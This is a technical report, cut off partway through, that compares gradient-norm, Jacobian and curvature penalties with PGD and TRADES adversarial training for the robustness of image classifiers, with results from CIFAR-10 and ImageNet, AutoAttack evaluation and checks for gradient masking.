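# Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties versus PGD adversarial training: robust accuracy and compute cost

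## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. A change too faint for a person to notice, computed for one particular picture, can make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a modern network that correctly labelled 84.19% of test photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. When an attacker could shift each colour value of each pixel by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the network's accuracy fell to 0.00%.

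Two families of training methods aim to make networks robust to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training attacks the images during training and trains the network on the attacked versions. Sensitivity penalties use the clean images and add a term to the training loss that grows when the loss or the output changes sharply around a clean image. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack. Sensitivity penalties take less in theory and have a neat mathematical argument behind them, but for years most researchers considered them much weaker. Whether those researchers were right depends a good deal on how robustness is measured, and several defences once looked strong only because they were tested with weak methods.

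### The budget and the two accuracies

An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length. The threat model defines which perturbations are allowed. The usual one, ℓ∞, allows any δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. This limit ε is called the perturbation budget. It is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attacker also knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which makes this a white-box setting.

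Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. Measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low, because an attack that fails on an image does not prove that every other attack would fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that none exists. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little unless the attack and its budget are reported with it.

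### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. With θ for the network's weights and L for the training loss, they look for

min over θ of E(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss.

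1. Start from the clean image or, more often, from a random point inside the budget.
2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep it within the valid range of 0 to 1.
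5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. PGD-K repeats them K times.

One pass through the loop is x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ), where Π is the clipping. The weight update then uses the gradient of the loss at the final attacked image. By Danskin's theorem, this gives a valid descent direction when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

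Madry et al. justified training against PGD empirically. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only loss gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD-7 at ε = 8/255, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20.

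The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full length ε and needs far less compute than PGD. At larger ε, however, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Later work calls the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it remains an active research problem. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to nearly 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM climbs, sometimes past clean accuracy. It attributes the collapse to the loss surface bending so sharply near the image that a straight step of fixed length overshoots the region containing adversarial examples.

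### TRADES and its weight β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. Either it already mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but a decision boundary passes within ε of it. Robust error is exactly the sum of the two, and their method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

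min over θ of E(x,y) [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term doesn't use the label, and measures only how much the attack changes the prediction. TRADES also uses PGD to maximise this term, but starts from a copy of the image with a little random noise added. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD would have no direction to move in if it started there.

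The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) controls the trade-off between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a range of values. At β = 0.1 it had 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Clean and robust accuracy were 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. In their toy example, points lie on a line and their labels alternate in strips of width ε. The perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but an attacker can make it misclassify every point. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack. A very small β favours the first classifier and a very large β favours the second. On a larger network, β = 6 gave 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD-20, and later evaluations usually use this TRADES model.

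TRADES can be seen as a penalty method because its second term penalizes change in the model's output. But it has to run an attack to find the input at which to measure that change, so this report groups it with adversarial training.

### Replacing the attack with a formula

Sensitivity penalties begin with the question of whether the inner maximum needs an attack. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss by a straight line:

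L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ gᵢ, with g = ∇ₓL(x)

The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε when gᵢ is positive and −ε when it is negative, and either way that pixel value adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Summing over the pixel values gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of absolute values. The worst-case loss inside the budget is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The maximising perturbation, ε · sign(g), is the FGSM step, so a penalty on this norm amounts to FGSM training with the attacked loss read off a straight line and never actually evaluated. Under an ℓ2 budget, which limits the total length of δ, the same argument produces the ℓ2 norm of the gradient.

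This reasoning depends on the approximation being accurate. The expansion drops the terms that describe how the gradient changes between x and x + δ, and in a deep network these can be larger than the terms it keeps.

There is solid evidence that robust networks have small input gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared published ImageNet networks and found that the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 for an ordinarily trained Swin-B (a transformer network for images) and 37.42 for an adversarially trained one. The penalties rely on the converse, that training for small gradients produces robust networks. This does not follow from the evidence above.

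### Four penalties, one formula each

Each penalty below is multiplied by a weight and added to the clean loss. Published versions differ in their norms and scaling.

The gradient-norm penalty punishes the slope of the loss:

R = ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise 0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁. They divide ε by σ = 0.225 because the network's input pixels are also divided by σ. With both coefficients set to 1, the objective would equal the Taylor estimate above. Because the penalty contains a gradient, computing the weight update requires differentiating through that gradient, which is called double backpropagation.

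The Jacobian penalty punishes the slope of the outputs. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the scores, called logits, that the network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities:

R = ‖J(x)‖²F = Σc Σᵢ (∂z_c/∂xᵢ)²

It sums over all classes and ignores the label.

The curvature penalty punishes change in the slope:

R = ‖∇ₓL(x + h·d) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

where d is a direction, usually taken from the sign of the gradient, and h is a step length. For small h it approximates the size of the loss's second derivative along d.

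The local-linearity penalty punishes the error of the straight line itself:

R = γ(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

Finding the maximum linearity error γ(x) takes a small attack of its own, which uses up part of the compute saved. In return, it gives a guarantee that a slope penalty lacks. By the definition of γ, the loss at any allowed perturbation is at most L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁ + γ(x). Penalizing only the gradient term or only γ is not enough. For example, a steep linear loss has zero curvature and zero linearity error, but an attacker can still increase it by following the gradient.

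A small calculation shows how the four quantities can differ. A two-class network computes a single score s, where a positive s means the right answer and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score is linear in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image, every weight has magnitude 0.05, and the image has s = 1. The clean loss is then 0.313. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is 0.269 × 153.6 = 41.3, where 0.269 is the probability the network gives to the wrong class and 153.6 is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. At a budget of 1/255, the Taylor estimate of 0.475 is fairly close to the true worst-case loss of 0.514. At 8/255, the estimate is 1.61 but the true worst-case loss is 3.84, because the attacker can push the score from 1 down to −3.8.

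Multiplying every weight of the first network, A, by ten gives a network B whose score is also ten times larger, so s = 10 at the same image. B makes the same decision as A on every possible image, so the two are equally robust.

| Quantity at ε = 8/255 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| ε times gradient norm | 1.30 | 0.002 |
| Taylor estimate of worst-case loss | 1.61 | 0.002 |
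| True worst-case loss | 3.84 | 38.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 7.68 | 768 |
| Curvature penalty, full step to the attacked image | 3.87 | 768 |
| Local-linearity error | 2.23 | 38.2 |

The clean loss and the gradient-norm penalty are both lower for B. On images that a network already classifies correctly, it can lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without moving any decision boundary. The other three quantities reveal when this has happened. Real training counteracts this effect, mainly through misclassified images, on which extra confidence raises the loss. The effect is still possible, so tests of such networks should account for it.

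### What AutoAttack contains, and why

PGD can overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size, which the user must tune, and to the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed across datasets and models, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

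The first, APGD-CE, is PGD on the cross-entropy loss without manual tuning. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, then resumes from the best point so far. Network B shows its weakness, which is that a very confident network has a tiny cross-entropy gradient. When the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in floating-point arithmetic, the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

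Targeted APGD uses the same climbing scheme on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i≠y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes nothing in this ratio, which closes the confidence loophole. The targeted variant, with a slightly different denominator, aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. In Croce and Hein's tests it was the most dependable of the four: on no deterministic model did it trail the best attack by as much as 12 points, against a worst case of 89 points for APGD-CE.

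FAB-T searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It uses logit gradients and remains effective on some networks whose loss gradients cause PGD to miss adversarial examples. The "T" again means that the attack targets one class at a time. The untargeted version needs the full Jacobian at every step, which takes too much computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

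Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image, checks the network's output scores and keeps the changes that help the attack, for up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it is included for networks whose gradients are useless for finding an attack.

The table shows the division of labour on four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's evaluation. The first two are the PGD and TRADES models already described, and the other two are defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). Robust accuracy is in percent, at 8/255 for the first row and 0.031 for the rest.

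| Model | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained models, the gradient attacks agree to within about two points. On Atzmon's model, the cross-entropy attack barely lowers accuracy, while the other three roughly halve it. Croce and Hein showed that dividing that model's logits by a constant restored PGD's strength. On Xiao's model, FAB-T fails entirely and the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy the most. Over 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one case, and by more than ten points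 in 13.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it has become the standard. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it to rank models. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still recommends AutoAttack with RobustBench over single-attack evaluations, but warns that testing at one budget gives an incomplete measure of robustness.

### Gradient masking

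A defence masks its gradients when it "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples, a phrase Athalye and colleagues take from earlier work. The examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all from one 2018 conference. They found that seven relied on masking, through operations with no derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

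Any method that shrinks input gradients can appear more robust than it is, because the standard attacks follow those gradients. A sensitivity penalty trains the network to have small gradients at the points where the attack begins. The loss of such a network may be low throughout the perturbation budget, or it may be flat close to the image and rise steeply a little further out. PGD may measure the same robust accuracy in both cases. Adversarial training is less exposed to this problem, though not immune, because it evaluates the loss away from the clean image, where a steep rise would show up in training.

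The usual checks look for results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly, such as accuracy rising when the attack takes more steps. Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, both check whether iterative attacks beat single-step ones. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues passes this check, with accuracy falling from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

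An attacker without the network's gradients should likewise do worse than one who has them. Two ways to test this are a gradient-free method such as Square Attack and a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD-7 perturbations transferred from an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack. If the transferred perturbations had lowered accuracy more than the direct attack, the network's gradients would be suspect.

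Accuracy should also fall to zero as ε grows, since an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that its own method's accuracy under PGD-20 falls from 43.65% at 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. It also sampled 100 random points around each image that PGD had failed on and found no adversarial examples, but this is a weak test, since Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, does not reach zero accuracy even when PGD has no budget limit.

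*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) adds a check that suits penalties because it tests the Taylor expansion directly. The check is to plot the loss under FGSM against ε and see whether the line is straight. Network B would fail because its loss stays near zero until about 1.7/255 and then rises sharply. A straight line is weaker evidence of linearity than a kink is of nonlinearity, because the plot covers only one direction out of thousands.

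Passing all of these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their warning signs might not catch every case, and *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that passed the checks but were still weaker than they looked, because one part of the attack's loss dominated the other and steered the search in a poor direction.

### When TRADES itself looks better than it is

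Gradient masking can also affect TRADES, one of the baselines. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same ResNet-18 with TRADES several times on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, one run had 24.41% robust accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another had 28.72% under PGD-10 and 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. This is a characteristic sign of masking, because Square Attack uses no gradients and still beat PGD-10, which does.

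They then counted the unstable runs, defined as those whose accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. At β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size they tried. At β = 3, all ten were unstable with batches of 128, seven with 256 and none with 512. At β = 6, one run in ten was unstable with batches of 128 and none with larger batches. Training was more stable with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6.

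Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL term. The attack pushes the clean and attacked predictions apart and the weight update pulls them together, but the term doesn't use the label to constrain either prediction. The network can then settle on a jagged loss surface where this particular attack gets stuck. In the epochs where this happened, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones. To fix this, they monitor how well the attack converges and, when a threshold is crossed, add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. Over repeated runs, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in runs without the problem.

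The usual β = 6 on CIFAR-10 looks fairly safe on this evidence, though six runs of one small architecture are not many. The risk is greater on harder datasets or with a lower β, where instability can bias a comparison in either direction. Comparing a new penalty with an unstable TRADES run under PGD makes the baseline look too strong. Choosing the TRADES checkpoint by its PGD accuracy, as is common, and then reporting AutoAttack accuracy may select an epoch with gradient masking, so that the penalty beats a baseline with half the robustness it should have had.

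## How did gradient-norm penalties fare against PGD training up to 2019?

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed the gradient-norm penalty in the early 1990s, before research on adversarial examples began. They called it double backpropagation and used it to help networks generalise to new data. Between 2017 and 2019, four papers tested it or a closely related penalty as a defence against attacks. Only two trained a PGD baseline, and all four appeared before AutoAttack.

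### Early tests on small networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. They trained a small convolutional network on three simple datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared the penalty with adversarial training that used FGSM at ε = 0.3 rather than PGD. The main attacks were FGSM and a variant that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at attack strengths up to the training value of ε = 0.3, and the penalty generally did better above it. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increased robustness "as much or more than adversarial training".

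That conclusion holds only for FGSM training, a weak baseline. Testing both methods with FGSM also mostly measures how well each resists a single step. The transfer results are better evidence, because the penalised networks resisted adversarial images computed on other networks better than those computed on themselves, as expected when gradients are not masked.

Ross and Doshi-Velez stopped using accuracy to evaluate their stronger attacks because the attacked images often looked like the target class. They showed 11 people attacked images and asked for the most plausible label. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images generated against the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an undefended one. This suggests that the penalty changed what the network responds to, but the study was small and did not include an adversarially trained network.

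In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested whether gradient penalties and adversarial training are equivalent in practice, as the Taylor estimate implies. They compared ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, single-step adversarial training and PGD-7 training, each at a range of strengths, on CIFAR-10 using a network with six convolutional layers. Under a PGD attack, all the methods gave about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability.

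This is the best result for the penalties from the period, but the attack's budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range. That is about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the Taylor expansion is most accurate at small budgets. Two findings in the paper's appendix suggest that the equivalence would weaken at larger ones. Both come from CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256×256 pixels:

- The loss rose about twice as steeply between a clean image and its attacked version as the gradient at the clean image predicted. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this might explain why PGD training works better in practice than single-step methods.
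- After about 50 epochs, gradient norms kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. A penalty acts only on training images, so a small gradient there doesn't guarantee a small one on new images.

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of each class output, which this report calls a Jacobian penalty. They did this to avoid the confidence loophole in the loss gradient. They trained three small networks on MNIST and attacked them with white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, again without a PGD-trained baseline.

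When the penalty was used alone, raising its weight from 0.1 to 50 increased accuracy under FGSM from 22.64% to 45.09% on one network and from 3.17% to 6.35% on another, while clean accuracy stayed near 99%. Seck and colleagues wrote that this was "clearly not enough to call it a robust model". Adding the penalty to FGSM adversarial training changed accuracy little. At ε = 0.3 and a penalty weight of 10, accuracy rose from 95.52% to 96.62% on one network and fell from 98.67% to 97.80% on another. To save time, these combined runs used a simplified penalty that adds up the derivatives across classes before taking absolute values, so derivatives of opposite sign cancel. If the outputs are probabilities, which always sum to 1, the derivatives cancel completely and the penalty has no effect.

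### A bound with three conditions

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledged that gradient penalties had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training, and argued that they could. They began with a loss whose sign shows whether the network is right:

ℓ(x) = max over i≠y of fᵢ(x) − f_y(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the network's output for class i. The loss is negative when the correct class has the highest output, and an attack succeeds when it raises the loss to zero. They also defined a linearisation error, the most by which the loss can exceed its straight-line approximation:

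ω(ε) = max over x and ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v·∇ℓ(x) ]

This is close to the γ(x) in the local-linearity penalty, except that ω is the worst case over all images. It limits the loss inside the budget in the same way, to ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ω(ε), where the norm is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. An attack has to bring the loss to zero, so the smallest successful perturbation is at least ε if

( −ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

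The inequality is easier to satisfy when three conditions hold:

1. The loss gap, −ℓ(x), is large, meaning that the correct class leads by a wide margin.
2. The gradient is small.
3. The linearisation error is small.

The gap matters because a network can shrink its gradients and its gap by the same factor without becoming more robust. In the earlier example, B's gap and gradient are both ten times larger than A's. With the score as the margin, the bound is 1/153.6 for A and 10/1,536 for B. Both equal the exact distance to the decision boundary, about 1.7/255, so B's extra confidence doesn't change the bound.

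Nobody can compute ω exactly for a real network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling images and perturbations and fitting a distribution to the largest values they saw. They describe the resulting bounds as heuristic, although they refer elsewhere in the paper to "rigorous certification".

### The squared norm and the finite difference

The bound doesn't say what form the penalty should take. Finlay and Oberman derived a squared norm by changing the attacker's constraint. Instead of a hard limit ε, the attacker may go any distance but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ). If the curvature of the loss is at most C, the loss at distance r is at most ℓ(x) + r‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + Cr²/2. Subtracting the cost r²/(2δ) and maximising over r gives an upper bound on the attacker's best result:

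ℓ(x) + (λ/2)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

The derivation requires δC < 1 and a twice-differentiable loss. The experiments used networks with ReLU activations, which have kinks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them. Later work got better results from gradient penalties on networks with smooth activations.

Finlay and Oberman also avoided double backpropagation, which they considered too slow for large networks. They computed the input gradient once, turned it into a direction d, and treated d as a constant. They then measured how much the loss changed over a short step h in that direction:

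‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ( (ℓ(x + h·d) − ℓ(x)) / h )²

For ℓ2 attacks, d is the gradient scaled to length 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values, which gives the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient up to a factor of N. The 2019 paper gives h = 0.01. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of that length in the ℓ∞ case moves each value by only about 0.05/255.

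The estimate is inexact because the loss is not linear between x and x + h·d. Finlay and Oberman saw this as an advantage, since training to reduce the estimate also reduces the linearisation error, their third condition.

### The CIFAR-10 results

"Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness" (2019) compared the penalty with PGD-7 adversarial training at two budgets, using a ResNeXt-34 network on CIFAR-10. It tested the networks by attacking 1,000 randomly chosen images with four methods and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The methods were PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which works on the margin between classes), the Boundary attack (which uses no gradients) and LogBarrier (which searches along the decision boundary). PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, but one of the other three did so on a significant share of images.

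The table gives their ℓ∞ results as the percentage of images misclassified, so lower is better. The last column is the upper limit on error at 8/255 that the estimated bound implies.

| Training method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Bound on error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 100 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 | 100 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 58.32 |
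| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 100 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 55.30 |

Finlay and Oberman wrote that, at both budgets, adversarial training was slightly more robust than their best models, "by about 5%", but took over twice as long to train. The table doesn't support the 5% figure at 8/255, where the penalty's error is 58.69%, 12.67 points higher than the 46.02% of the network adversarially trained at that budget. At 2/255, the penalty's error is 1.67 points higher than that of the network trained at 2/255 and 4.39 points lower than that of the one trained at 8/255. Adversarial training leads by close to 5 points only at 8/255, where the network trained at 2/255, a quarter of the test budget, has an error 4.79 points lower than the penalty's.

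That network is also the hardest comparison for the penalty, because it has lower error than the best penalised network on clean images and at both budgets. Its lead at 2/255 is too small to mean much, since a figure from 1,000 images has a sampling uncertainty of about 2 to 3 points. The 12.67-point gap is much too large for sampling to explain.

In the last row, the attacks produced 58.69% error at 8/255, although the bound puts the error at no more than 55.30%. Finlay and Oberman note that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate. Since attacks can exceed it, the bound cannot rule out gradient masking.

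They also reported that, under ℓ2 attacks, the penalised network with λ = 1 took a larger average perturbation to fool (0.81) than the network trained with PGD-7 at 8/255 (0.74). But the PGD-7 network was trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network had higher clean error (20.31% compared with 16.33%).

### The step size behind the best result

Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, the journal version of the paper, corrected an important detail. The best ℓ∞ result came from h = 0.1, not from the 0.01 that the 2019 paper gives. This version also reports what happened at other step sizes and with an exact penalty computed by double backpropagation, all at λ = 1:

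| Penalty computation | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (double backpropagation) | 12.62 | 33.95 | 80.37 |
| h = 0.0001 | 39.68 | 50.95 | 84.20 |
| h = 0.001 | 25.84 | 38.81 | 78.65 |
| h = 0.01 | 14.47 | 26.54 | 69.91 |
| h = 0.1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
| h = 1 | 5.51 | 45.93 | 83.86 |

The gap to PGD-7 training at 8/255 is 34.35 points with the exact penalty, compared with 12.67 with the inexact estimate. The inexact estimate therefore accounts for most of the method's success, which fits Finlay and Oberman's argument about the linearisation error. At h = 0.1, the step moves each pixel value by about 0.5/255, far enough for the curvature of the loss to affect the estimate, so the most successful penalty of the period was partly a curvature penalty. Curvature can't explain everything, because the estimate should approach the exact penalty as h shrinks,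 but h = 0.0001 gave more than three times the exact penalty's clean error. Numerical or training problems probably contributed.

The exact ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 barely reduced the average gradient norm, which it targets, from 3.05 without a defence to 2.75. The finite-difference estimate of the penalty reduced it to 0.35, slightly below the 0.40 of PGD-7 training at 8/255. The linearisation error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 was 1.31 with the exact penalty and 0.02 with either the estimate or adversarial training.

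The journal version also adds a baseline that needs less compute, "free" adversarial training, which Finlay and Oberman ran with two settings. At 8/255, its error was 63.95% with one setting and 61.48% with the other, compared with 58.69% for the penalty. The penalty was therefore competitive with one fast form of adversarial training, but not with the standard form.

### ImageNet without a baseline

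On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the squared ℓ2 penalty. They didn't train an adversarial baseline because it would have taken too long. They reported top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest outputs. With λ = 1, clean top-5 error rose from 6.94% to 10.26%, while adversarial top-5 error fell from 90.21% to 52.79% at 2/255 and from 98.94% to 95.93% at 8/255.

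The penalty helped considerably at the small budget and hardly at all at the large one. These figures can't be used to compare it with PGD training or with the usual ImageNet results, which use top-1 accuracy at 4/255. ImageNet may also be a harder setting for any gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for common networks at the start of training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its gradient norm would start out about seven times larger. In their experiments on enlarged images, this growth with image size persisted after training unless the regularisation was strong.

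### What AutoAttack might have changed

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in March 2020, too late for the 2019 paper to use it. The journal version, which Finlay and Oberman revised that December, still uses their original four attacks. The penalty's measured robust accuracy of 41.31% at 8/255 is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

A complete collapse in accuracy seems unlikely. The Carlini–Wagner attack works on margins, so it is less affected by overconfident networks, and the Boundary attack doesn't use gradients at all. But the attacks may not have been at full strength, since they left the undefended network with 29.18% accuracy at 2/255, which is high. AutoAttack would probably lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy too, so the gap could widen or narrow.

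The closest later evidence comes from a different gradient-norm penalty, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used in 2024 to train a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, accuracy was 47% with the penalty and 49% with PGD-3 adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, both fell by about 7 points, to 39.60% and about 42%, a gap of 2.45 points. This suggests that a gradient-norm penalty doesn't have to mask gradients more than adversarial training does, although the study didn't test Finlay and Oberman's networks. The adversarially trained baseline was also weak, with a clean accuracy of only 70%, compared with 83.67% for Finlay and Oberman's PGD-7 network at the same budget, so a better-trained baseline might have widened the gap.

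## How close do gradient-norm penalties come on networks with smooth activations?

The study behind that CIFAR-10 comparison was mainly about ImageNet, where gradient penalties had never come close to adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained only on clean images, using the exact penalty with double backpropagation, and got within five points of the best published adversarial training. They attribute this to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Most older image networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Transformers usually use GeLU, which has almost the same shape but bends smoothly.

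### The ImageNet result

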